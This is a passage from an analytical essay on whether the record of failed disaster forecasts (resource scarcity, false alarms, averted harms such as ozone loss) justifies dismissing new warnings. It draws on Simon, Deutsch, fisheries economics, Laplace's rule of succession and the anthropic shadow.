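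Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of the study but disputed its other verdicts, objecting that it classified risks as "real" on weak grounds. It sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Such methods could classify even nonexistent dangers as real, which would explain why so few false alarms remained. His objection is supported by the study's inclusion among the real risks of monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators regard as safe in ordinary amounts.

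The researchers also make their sympathies clear when they conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and suggest that industry deliberately spread some of the claims of over-regulation. To their credit, they published their verdict on every case and acknowledged that others might sort the cases differently.

### Opposite verdicts on the same dangers

*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reported an even more lopsided count in the other direction. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, asked experts for past alarms similar to the one about global warming. They received 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that forecast a man-made environmental catastrophe, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate.

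Our Climate Today's *Paper* (2010) reprints an early version of their list. The list includes Malthus, Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*, but also listeria in cheese and salmonella in eggs. Several entries are also among the 88 cases.

| Danger | Green | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | False alarm | Real risk |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | False alarm | Real risk |
| Radon gas in homes | False alarm | Real risk |
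| Second-hand smoke | False alarm | Real risk (lung cancer) |
| Mercury in fish | False alarm | Real risk |
| Mad cow disease | False alarm | Undecided |
| Fluoride in drinking water | False alarm | Unregulated alarm |

The two teams disagreed partly about what "false" means. According to PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), the 26 alarms were false "either completely" or so far that the remedy did more harm than the problem. By that standard, a warning about a real danger counts as a false alarm if the government's response does enough harm. Whether a response did more harm than good is a separate question from whether the forecaster was right.

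The scoring is hard to defend. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) checked the two entries he knew about. He had worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and is believed to cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, which seemed to mean that radon prevents cancer. Gelman also doubted that a danger with such clear limits belonged in the same class as global warming.

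Green and Armstrong discarded 45 of the 71 suggested cases and had strong views about the answer, though they claimed that their findings did not depend on which cases they included. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011), Armstrong, Green and Soon reported the same count to a committee of Congress, called the alarm the work of an "anti-scientific political movement", and recommended that the government stop funding climate change research. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) repeats the count and states that none of the 23 resulting government actions did any good, which would mean that restricting asbestos and lead in petrol, both on the list, had no benefit.

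### A fairer sample

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, chose cases in a better way. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had included them because they were controversial. With almost thirty more years of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

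This is a success rate of 58 percent. With only 31 cases, the true rate for controversies of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent. The sample excludes warnings that the press ignored and warnings that everybody accepted at once. The cases named in Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks* include thalidomide, X-rays and asbestos, which are serious hazards but do not threaten civilisation.

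Mazur also looked for ways to recognise a valid warning early. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also true more often when the press was not already full of other health scares. Those that received exaggerated publicity were neither more nor less likely to be valid.

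These results give some support to the inference about sources, because who issues a warning matters. But they count against the common assumption that a sensational warning is probably false. The rule about institutions also has important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, a journalist with no post at a research institution, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) made DDT a public issue.

### Missed warnings

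Green and Armstrong list the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol as false alarms, but both are among the best-documented cases of missed warnings. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 government inspectors found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Britain began to regulate the dust the following year but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain, because the cancers it causes can take decades to appear.

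American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year, fumes from the additive killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further studies. The United States began to phase out the lead only in the 1970s. *Lead* (Mudway, 2024) describes how evidence of harm to children's intelligence and behaviour led to a worldwide end to leaded petrol in 2021. The average American child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and less than 1 by the 2010s.

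A single warning can belong to two categories, as the warning about leaded petrol does. For fifty years it was a missed warning, and children were harmed as a result. Governments then acted and averted the harm that continued use would have done to later children.

The European Environment Agency devotes nine chapters to missed warnings about health, including lead, vinyl chloride and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It describes false alarms as "few and far between" by comparison. But its editors and advisers chose those nine cases, and nobody counted the total number of missed warnings. For its 2001 volume, the agency asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none it considered suitable, although the swine flu programme had been notorious since 1976. These chapters are strong evidence that ignoring warnings can do great harm, but like an optimist's list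 of failed prophecies, they provide little evidence of how often it does.

### Averted harms

When an environmental problem disappears from the news, people may have solved it, it may never have existed, or it may be as bad as ever and people have stopped caring. Alexander examines these possibilities in *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He considers American smog largely solved and credits much of the improvement to the Clean Air Act, which he says has prevented about 200,000 deaths from lung disease.

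The ozone layer is a clearer case because scientists can test what the action achieved. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to ban it.

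Since then the amount of these gases in the air has fallen and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated what would have happened if production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. A later breach of the ban also tested its effect. After 2012, factories in eastern China made one of the banned gases, CFC-11, and its concentration in the air fell more slowly. When the illegal production stopped, the faster decline resumed. In the first section's example, somebody had to look at the old brake pads to tell an averted harm from a false alarm. Scientists were able to make the equivalent check for the ozone layer.

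The year-2000 computer bug is more disputed. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. Many small firms and schools did almost nothing and seldom had trouble.

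Defenders of the repairs reply that some of the countries that spent little had less to repair, because they had fewer computers or newer ones without the fault. They also used software that American companies had already corrected. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison between countries, but it does not explain why so many unprepared firms in the United States had so little trouble.

The evidence that the millennium bug was real is better than the evidence for how much danger it posed. Engineers could test a computer by setting its clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999, and these tests revealed real faults. An unfixed fault in a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. So the repairs averted some harm, but the forecasts that banks and power grids would collapse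 were probably exaggerated, and nobody knows how much of the money spent on repairs was necessary.

### Assurances of safety that failed

Some optimistic forecasts have also failed badly. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns of the dangers of advanced systems, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had admired this example but realised in his Astral Codex Ten essay that it has the same flaw as the coffee story. Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong, but scientists have been right to call other things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

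A numerical forecast of safety is easier to score. According to Hansen and Tickner, the Rasmussen report, an American government study of 1975, estimated that an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island had between a 1 in 250 and a 1 in 25,000 chance of happening in each year that a reactor operates. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years when the accident happened in 1979. The chance of at least one such accident by then was about 84 percent at the highest rate but only 2 percent at the lowest. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the lowest rate but not against the highest. The estimates also left out human error, which contributed heavily to the accident.

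The British government underestimated the danger of mad cow disease, and the worst forecasts overestimated it. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras to show that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. In 2000 one team of epidemiologists put the upper limit at about 136,000 deaths, but the disease has so far killed 178 people in Britain. A tally of which warnings came true therefore has to specify whether it is scoring the warning that people could catch the disease or the forecasts of how many would die.

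### Whether smaller harms bear on forecasts of collapse

Optimists have a good answer to much of this evidence. They can accept that new technology sometimes hurts people and still argue that people overestimate the danger of new things and are too ready to expect the end of the world. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains, but society did not collapse. Forecasts that modern civilisation would fall still have a success rate close to zero, however many warnings of smaller harms came true.

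Some defenders of past pessimists try to improve their record by counting warnings about culture. Critics of writing feared that people would stop memorising things, and few people now know long poems by heart. Other pessimists would be appalled that children no longer roam alone or that casual blasphemy is normal. These pessimists were often right on their own terms, and their descendants laugh at them mainly because values have changed. Optimists can answer with fears that were mistaken, such as the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children into satanists. Both sides are again choosing their examples, and predictions of declining manners have little to do with predictions that most people will die.

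The optimists are right to separate warnings by severity, and Mazur's 58 percent is a poor starting estimate for a forecast of human extinction. But their figure of nearly zero depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count. Alexander points out that prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. The Black Death is a weak example because it is hard to name anyone who forecast it, but many people foresaw another European war, and epidemiologists warned early about AIDS, which has killed more than 40 million people. Optimists can exclude both because civilisation survived them, but if they set the threshold after seeing how each case turned out, they can always place it just above the worst warning that came true.

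Averted harms cause a similar problem. Losing two-thirds of the ozone layer would have damaged crops and health worldwide. A count based only on whether disaster came would record Molina and Rowland's warning as a failed forecast, even though it was correct and helped prevent the disaster.

The failed forecasts also vary greatly in quality. Preachers have announced dates for the Rapture, when Christians would rise to heaven, dozens of times. Each failure is good evidence against the next such announcement but almost no evidence against a forecast based on measurements. Without these announcements, far fewer forecasts of collapse remain, and some of those, such as the famine forecasts of the 1960s, share assumptions and so are not independent. As the calculation in the first section showed, it would not be very surprising if a small number of independent forecasts all failed, even if each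 had deserved a modest probability.

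## Explanations of why the forecasts failed

Past failed warnings are evidence that the next one will fail only if the causes of those failures still operate. Simon accepted this in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource* (1996). He called a prediction from past data sound if past and future belong to "the same statistical universe", meaning that the conditions behind the data will continue. Before extending a price trend into the future, he asked whether there was a convincing reason to expect a break with the past, and then whether a reasonable explanation fitted the trend. He would do without the explanation if the data were overwhelming. Optimists have since offered several explanations, which do not all support the same expectations.

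### Simon's mechanism

Simon accepted that growing populations and incomes make a resource scarcer at first. The price rises, and Human Progress lists the four responses he expected: people consume less, search for new supplies, invent or discover substitutes, and recycle. In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations* he adds that many inventors fail at their own expense, but that in a free society some eventually succeed and the price ends up lower than before the shortage. People end up better off because they can keep using a discovery after the shortage that prompted it has ended.

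Lamp oil was one of Simon's examples. Whale oil became expensive in the United States in the first half of the nineteenth century. In Simon's account, which the John Locke Foundation reprints, people turned to oils from rapeseed, olives, linseed and pine trees, then to oil from coal, and then to kerosene, made from petroleum that seeped out of the ground. Demand raised the price of kerosene from $0.75 to $2.00 a gallon, which led people to look for more petroleum. Edwin Drake drilled his well in Pennsylvania in 1859. According to Simon's *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, drilling had cut the price of a barrel of petroleum from $4 to 35 cents by 1862, and better refining and transport cut the price of kerosene from 58 cents a gallon to 26 between 1865 and 1870. The price of whale oil fell from a peak of at least $2.50 to well below a dollar, and middle-class families could afford to light their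 homes at night.

The dates support Simon's account less well than he implies. The price of whale oil peaked around 1866, seven years after Drake's well and just after a civil war in which Confederate raiders burned dozens of whaling ships, so the peak did not prompt the search for substitutes. But the price had already risen considerably by the mid-1850s, when the first kerosene makers started business.

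Burned oil cannot be recycled, but people recycle copper and also replace it. They want telephone wires only for the calls they carry, and Menke notes in *Cornucopians and Convervation* that glass fibres and radio waves now carry most calls.

The remedy for a shortage can take a long time. Simon writes that English ironmakers burned so much charcoal in the sixteenth century that Parliament restricted the felling of trees for iron and the building of new foundries. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* quotes Jevons's description of ironmakers moving to Ireland and using up its woods as well. Abraham Darby first smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, but most ironmakers did not adopt it for another half-century. Historians disagree about how severe the wood shortage was, but even on Simon's account the solution took more than a century, and the delay was tolerable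 because expensive iron did not threaten people's lives.

In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, Simon also argues that experts overlooked all this because they assume present technology, which is like forecasting twentieth-century copper output from eighteenth-century picks and shovels. American officials kept making this mistake with oil. In 1885 the Geological Survey saw little or no chance of finding oil in California. In 1914 the Bureau of Mines put all future production at 5.7 billion barrels, about ten years' supply. In 1939, and again in 1951, officials said the reserves would last thirteen years. Many optimists quote this list, but they usually leave out Simon's caution that it does not prove every future gloomy forecast about oil wrong.

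Simon also answered critics who compared his extrapolations to the optimism of someone jumping off the Eiffel Tower. He said a jumper knows in advance that the ground is there, whereas nobody had produced persuasive evidence of a similar break in the supply of energy. This is a good reply for oil and copper. But it also implies that a trend should not be extrapolated where such evidence exists, so an optimist who uses Simon's argument still has to examine the evidence for each new danger.

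Simon was less careful about the very long run. He claimed that libraries already held the technology to feed, clothe and power an ever-growing population for seven billion years. But even at a growth rate of 1 percent a year, human bodies would outweigh the Earth in about 3,000 years. *Perilous Optimism*, a critique of Simon, rightly appeals to "fundamental natural laws" against such claims, but those laws don't limit the copper supply in any way that matters in the next century.

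A more practical doubt is whether the cause will stay as strong as it was. Simon relied on a growing number of people to find solutions, and *Would Julian Simon worry?* (Collins, 2011) discusses Caplan's suggestion that anyone who accepts Simon's argument should therefore worry about falling fertility. Some of Simon's successors do now worry about too little growth. Crawford, for example, writes in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* that we should fear stagnation, not depletion.

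### Boserup on crowded land

Simon's mechanism works through prices, but the Danish economist Ester Boserup described one that can work in villages with hardly any market. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), she argued that the size of the population determines how people farm, whereas Malthus had thought that the food supply determines the size of the population.

Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest with axes and fire, plant in the ash for a year or two, and then leave it for twenty years or more to grow back. As their numbers grow, they have to return sooner. If they rest the land for six to ten years, only bushes regrow, and the farmers need hoes to deal with the weeds. If they rest it for only a year or two, grass takes over, and they need a plough to break up the roots. Eventually they plant every year, or several times a year with irrigation and manure.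 When farmers plant for two years and rest the land for twenty, only one-eleventh of it bears a crop at any time, so anyone who uses current harvests to estimate how many people the land can feed will get a figure that is far too low.

In Boserup's account, each more intensive method of farming produces more food per acre but usually less per hour of work, so people may know of a method for generations and not use it until they must.

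The evidence from later cases is mixed. In the 1930s officials in Machakos, a hilly district of Kenya, feared that erosion would ruin the land. By 1990 the district's population had grown almost sixfold, farmers had terraced the slopes, and farm output per person had roughly tripled. Farmers could also sell their produce in nearby Nairobi. In the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's much-disputed account, rice farmers in colonial Java put more and more labour into the same terraces and stayed poor. Boserup explains why crowding need not bring famine, but she gives much less reason to expect, as Simon did, that people will end up better off.

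### Deutsch and Popper on prophecy

Simon thought businesses could count on invention. He wrote that if they pay engineers to find a faster way to milk cows, the engineers will find one, and that this is "as predictable in the aggregate as the fact that cows will produce milk". Deutsch was also optimistic, but he started from nearly the opposite premise.

Zender quotes Deutsch's distinction between prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer can predict an eclipse because no discovery made before then will change the Moon's orbit. A forecast of famine in thirty years depends on what farmers will know by then, so Deutsch counts it as prophecy. He adds that prophecy creates "a bias towards pessimism", because people can often foresee a problem from facts they already know, but its solution may depend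 on an idea no one has had yet.

In his chapter "Unsustainable", Deutsch recalls a warning from the 1970s that colour television could not last. The red in the picture came from europium, a rare element with no known substitute, and the Earth's accessible supply would run out after a few hundred million more sets. Manufacturers later replaced the picture tube with flat screens that work on another principle. (The lamps behind many early flat screens used a little europium too, but the predicted shortage still did not stop people watching in colour.)

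Deutsch drew on the philosopher Karl Popper. The blog ayjay reprints Popper's summary of his argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. There can be no theory of history that supports predictions as physics does.
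5. "Historicism", Popper's name for the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

He defended the second step on logical grounds, arguing that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

Even so, the second step is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction about knowledge. A company that starts a drug trial can predict that in three years it will probably know whether the drug works, and a government that pays a thousand chemists can expect some useful compounds. Simon's point about engineers is sound to this extent. But no one can foresee the content of a discovery (nobody in 1900 could have described a transistor), so no one can foresee whether it will solve the particular problem people are worried about.

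Popper's argument undermines confident optimism as much as confident pessimism. Farnam Street illustrates his view that progress so far is a trend, not a law, with the example of someone who carefully watches a single caterpillar but cannot foresee the butterfly. Deutsch goes further, saying that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can give even its probability. He criticised the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century, but the same rule also prevents an optimist from putting the chance at 99 percent.

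Deutsch accepts this consequence. *The Principle of Optimism* reprints his statement that optimism is in the first instance "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and elsewhere in the book he criticises "blind optimism", or acting as if one knew that the bad outcome will not happen. Optimists who cite both him and Simon therefore can't dismiss forecasts of disaster as mere prophecy, without answering them on their merits, and also draw confidence from a long fall in copper prices. The dismissal assumes that the growth of knowledge is too irregular to extrapolate, while the confidence assumes that it is regular enough.

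The claim about bias is only half right. When forecasters consider a known problem, such as a shortage of europium, they do tend to leave out solutions that do not exist yet, but they also leave out dangers that do not exist yet. Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and no forecaster at the time could have listed ozone damage among coming problems. Someone forecasting the century's energy supply in 1900 would probably have underestimated both the fuel available and the danger from bombs. Deutsch's argument does not show which of these two errors is larger.

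### Soluble problems and deadlines

Deutsch holds that every problem can be solved unless a law of physics forbids the solution. This does not imply that people will solve a problem before it harms them, and he does not claim that it does. When people fail, he writes, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

Bubonic plague was a solvable problem when it reached Europe in 1347, because the antibiotic streptomycin cures most patients who receive it early. But chemists did not isolate streptomycin until 1943, and the plague killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years of its arrival.

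Suppose research has a 5 percent chance each year of producing a remedy for some danger. If the research continues indefinitely, a remedy is certain to come. But the chance of having it within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent, and within fifty years it is 92 percent. If the danger strikes in the tenth year, before a remedy is found, later research can help only if people survive to continue it.

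Deutsch's optimism also depends on the kind of society facing the problem. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he attributes the collapse on Easter Island to a static society that could not solve new problems, rather than to the loss of its trees. Times Higher Education's review of the book describes his contrast between open societies such as Athens, where people could criticise and innovate, and closed ones such as Sparta.

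Deutsch also issues warnings himself. In Horgan's interview with him, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he called worries about overpopulation and resource depletion "fundamentally flawed", but said that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is essential and that people are delaying it.

### Ridley and Pinker on the appeal of bad news

Matt Ridley and the psychologist Steven Pinker ask why people go on believing forecasts of disaster. In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), Ridley grants that the world would end in disaster if it continued as it is, but argues, as Simon did, that it never continues as it is because people change their ways. He adds a psychological explanation, that people hate losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning the same sum, and that each generation thinks it lives at a turning point. He also suggests that pessimism may be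 partly genetic, since only about 20 percent of people have two copies of a gene variant that one study linked to noticing pleasant pictures.

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) relies mainly on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News consists largely of sudden bad events, while improvements are usually gradual, so people who follow the news overestimate danger. Pinker cites Kalev Leetaru's computer analysis of the emotional tone of the *New York Times* from 1945 to 2005 and of translated broadcasts from 130 countries from 1979 to 2010. Both became gloomier over decades in which, by Pinker's figures, people became healthier and richer. In two decades of polls he cites, more Europeans expected their own finances to improve than to worsen, but more expected their country's situation to worsen than to improve. He also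 cites an experiment by psychologist Teresa Amabile in which readers thought the writers of hostile book reviews more intelligent than the writers of kind ones.

The genetic evidence is poor. The study tested only about a hundred people, and far larger studies of the same gene have since found no reliable link to depression. The polls and news analysis are better evidence, but they concern the public's mood, so they help explain why *The Population Bomb* sold millions of copies, not why Ehrlich got the numbers wrong. His errors had more to do with two bad harvests and a low opinion of the new wheat.

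The same habits of mind can also make people complacent. If people judge danger by the examples they remember, they will underestimate disasters that have not happened in living memory, such as human extinction. Pinker himself reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that those who saw everything through one big idea did worst. They included both people who were sure that the world was running out of everything and others who were sure that it would always find substitutes.

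### Fisheries without owners

Several important fish stocks collapsed after warnings that they would, although the psychological explanation implies that warnings about fish would be exaggerated too. According to the Hoover Institution, economists and biologists gave these warnings in the 1950s and 1960s. The cod off Newfoundland supported a catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1992 so few were left that Canada closed the fishery, putting some 30,000 people out of work. It did not reopen the main commercial fishery until 2024, when it limited the catch to 18,000 tonnes.

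De Alessi (2010), who was himself fairly hopeful about fish, reports in *The State of the Worlds Fisheries* that Simon claimed no limit to the harvest of wild seafood was in sight. But the world's wild catch stopped growing in the mid-1990s. The Boston Fed's *The Last Hunting Economy* describes crews working harder and harder to catch fewer, smaller and younger fish.

In an open-access fishery, where anyone may fish, the higher prices that scarcity brings make the shortage worse. Suppose a cod is worth $1 today and would be worth $3 next year, after it has grown and bred. An owner of the whole fishery would wait. A skipper who shares the water with nineteen equally good skippers has a one-in-twenty chance of catching that cod next year, so leaving it is worth 15 cents to him, and he catches it now. If scarcity doubles the price, he earns $2 for it and buys better sonar, which helps him catch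 more fish.

The mechanism helped people who eat fish more than it helped the fish or the fishing towns. High prices encouraged fish farming, which now produces more than half of the world's fish and shellfish. Similarly, kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps but did not save the whales. In the twentieth century, whalers with engine-powered ships and exploding harpoons killed nearly three million of them, largely for margarine and soap.

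Optimists blame the lack of property rights. Simon's own theory required such rights. MasterResource quotes his condition that each person should pay the full cost his activities impose on others. Property rights have a fair record as a remedy. Reason credits the health of Maine's lobster fishery partly to "harbor gangs", who treat local waters as communal property and cut the traps of intruders. Resources for the Future's *Rights Based Fishing* recommends property rights for fisheries generally. In 2008 Christopher Costello and colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those that gave each fisherman a tradable share of the catch had collapsed about half as often as the rest.

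But creating and enforcing those rights takes a political decision. The price of cod did not prompt one, and although biologists' warnings could have, governments did too little about them for more than twenty years. In any case, no group could keep others from using the atmosphere.

### The conditions for correction

Simon came close to stating the conditions when he considered whether prudent people should guard against even a small risk of running out of minerals. He thought there was little need, because a mineral shortage does not endanger life and appears slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond. He also argued that other materials can replace the scarce one, that a larger and richer population is better able to cope, and that nuclear fission could supply energy indefinitely. He added that risk matters more for pollution.

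These reasons and the cases above suggest that the forecasts failed under four conditions. People noticed the harm while it was still small. They had time to respond, more than a century in the case of charcoal. Someone stood to gain by responding, as Drake did but the cod skippers did not. And people could survive their mistakes, so hundreds of drillers could sink dry wells and lose only money.

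| Danger | Visible early harm | Time to respond | Gain from responding | Survivable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of a metal | Yes, a higher price | Decades | Yes | Yes |
| Slowly growing food shortage | Yes | Years or decades | Partly, since the hungriest can pay least | For most people |
| Collapse of an open-access fishery | Yes, smaller catches | Years or decades | Only if someone limits access | Yes, but stocks may not recover |
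| Loss of the ozone layer | No, until chemists looked for it | Decades | Little before governments acted | Only if found in time |
| Climate change | Yes, but most of it comes later | Decades | Little without taxes or rules | Disputed at the extreme |
| Nuclear war | Only crises and near misses | Minutes, once missiles are in the air | Everyone gains from peace, but a state may gain from threats | Perhaps not |
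| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps none before it spreads | Weeks or months | Yes, for vaccine makers | Perhaps not |

Most of the famous failed forecasts are about the dangers in the first two rows of the table, so their failure is evidence mainly about dangers of that kind. For dangers further down, there is less reason to expect people to correct the problem without a warning. Scientists can partly make up for a missing condition, as Molina and Rowland did when they calculated the effect of CFCs before anyone had seen harm.

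The last two dangers exist only because of new knowledge, the resource that Simon and Deutsch trusted to solve problems. Simon's mechanism may increase such dangers, because demand and competition make useful techniques cheaper and more widely available, including techniques for building a virus. A falling price is beneficial only if nearly everyone who can afford the product will use it harmlessly. Many researchers would count advanced AI among these dangers.

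In *The Grand Theory*, Simon gave a deeper reason for his confidence. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argued that societies whose customs used up more than they created died out, so the customs people have inherited favour survival. He limited this argument to conditions "not too different from the past", and doubted whether societies had yet developed reliable ways of dealing with pollution. A new weapon or disease may fall outside those conditions. This selection also needs many separate societies, so that some can fail while others carry on, and it cannot prepare them for a danger that threatens all of them at once.

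Optimists reply that stopping growth would be dangerous too. In a passage that DBx (2024) reprints on the blog Cafe Hayek, Simon writes that risk is "not all in one direction", because the social changes needed to prevent growth could also bring catastrophe. He asks what laws would enforce such a policy and how people would react to being told they could not earn more or have more children. A society that stops learning also remains exposed to the dangers it already faces, such as natural epidemics.

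Trammell and Aschenbrenner formalize this reply in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They accept that faster technological progress may raise the annual risk of catastrophe for a while, but argue that it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. First, people spend less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year and lasts 200 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, that level lasts 100 years and the total risk falls to about 10 percent. Second, richer societies will give up more for safety, so risk may rise and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

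This is a better answer than pointing to copper, because it deals with dangers that technology creates. It also has clear limits, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. If faster progress adds to the danger, the benefit can disappear. In the example, doubling the yearly risk to 0.2 percent brings the total back to 18 percent. Their second reason requires governments to buy the safety they can afford, and the result may not hold if policy fails badly enough. They also assume that every field speeds up together, so their conclusion does not cover a world in which people learn to make a dangerous technology much faster than they learn to control it.

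## What surviving past warnings can prove

Many optimists cite the number of failed forecasts and humanity's survival without ever explaining why the forecasts failed. Probability theory can show how strong this evidence is on its own, which depends heavily on how confident the failed forecasters were.

As calculated in the first section, twenty independent warnings that each had a 5 percent chance of coming true would all fail about 36 percent of the time. Five independent warnings that each had a 50 percent chance would all fail only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). Five failures are therefore stronger evidence against forecasters who gave 50 percent than twenty failures are against forecasters who gave 5 percent.

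| Probability each warning deserved | All of 5 fail | All of 20 fail | All of 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | One in a million | Practically never |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 1 percent | Practically never |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |

A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that a certain kind of warning comes true 5 percent of the time or never. After twenty failures and no successes, she should give the 5 percent view a probability of about 26 percent. If she had started with 50 percent in place of 5 percent, she should now give that view about one chance in a million. The failures are therefore much stronger evidence against claims that a catastrophe is likely than against claims that there is a small risk of one.

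A run of failed warnings can't push the estimated success rate of such warnings very low. After n failures in a row, the highest success rate that still has at least a 5 percent chance of producing such a run is roughly 3 ÷ n. More exactly, it is about 14 percent after twenty failures and 3 percent after a hundred. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand this way would take about 3,000 independent failures, and nobody has collected nearly that many failed forecasts of collapse.

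The independence of failed forecasts matters as much as their number, and the famine forecasts of the 1960s shared assumptions. In the extreme case, twenty forecasts rest entirely on one assumption. If that assumption has a 5 percent chance of being right, all twenty forecasts will fail 95 percent of the time, so their failures are no stronger evidence than a single failure.

### Laplace's rule of succession

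The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) worked out what to expect after a run of results when nothing else is known. His rule of succession assumes that the cases share one unknown success rate and that, at the start, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n cases with s successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If all n past warnings failed, the estimated probability that the next one will come true is 1 ÷ (n + 2). This is the average of all possible rates p at which warnings come true, each weighted by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n failures at that rate. The estimate is about 4.5 percent after twenty failures and about 1 percent after a hundred.

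An optimist who accepts these figures must also accept that, by the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next m warnings comes true after n failures is m ÷ (n + m + 1). For twenty new warnings after twenty failures, that is 20 ÷ 41, or 49 percent. Each new warning is probably wrong, but someone who dismisses all twenty has only a 51 percent chance of being right about all of them.

The starting assumption also affects the result. The rule gives the first warning a 50 percent chance of coming true, which is far too high for the end of civilisation. Someone who starts with an average estimate of 1 percent, held as firmly as if she had already seen 98 warnings fail, would lower it only to 0.83 percent after twenty more failures. The record lowers high starting estimates the most.

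Above all, the rule assumes that the cases are alike. It gives the warning in the next health controversy a 58 percent chance of proving valid if the past cases are Mazur's 31, of which 18 proved valid, and the next forecast of collapse a 4.5 percent chance if the past cases are twenty failed ones. It can't determine which set a new warning belongs to. It also doesn't work on a list compiled to show failures, because selecting only failures makes s zero.

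Laplace assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and used the rule to put the odds that it would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were incomparably higher for anyone who understood what makes it rise, which the rule ignores. Similarly, knowing why past forecasts failed can justify more confidence that a new one will fail than the rule gives if the same causes still operate, and less if they do not.

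### The anthropic shadow

These calculations assume that people would have recorded a catastrophe if one had come, but nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) argued that the geological record therefore cannot show whether Earth's rate of catastrophes is typical. People can't find traces of a past catastrophe that would have prevented their existence, even though one that large could still happen. He was answering scientists who think that complex life needs an unusually well-tuned rate of catastrophes and must therefore be rare.

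Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the effect its name. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with a chance P of happening in some past period and a chance Q that humans survive it. Among histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in the past is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

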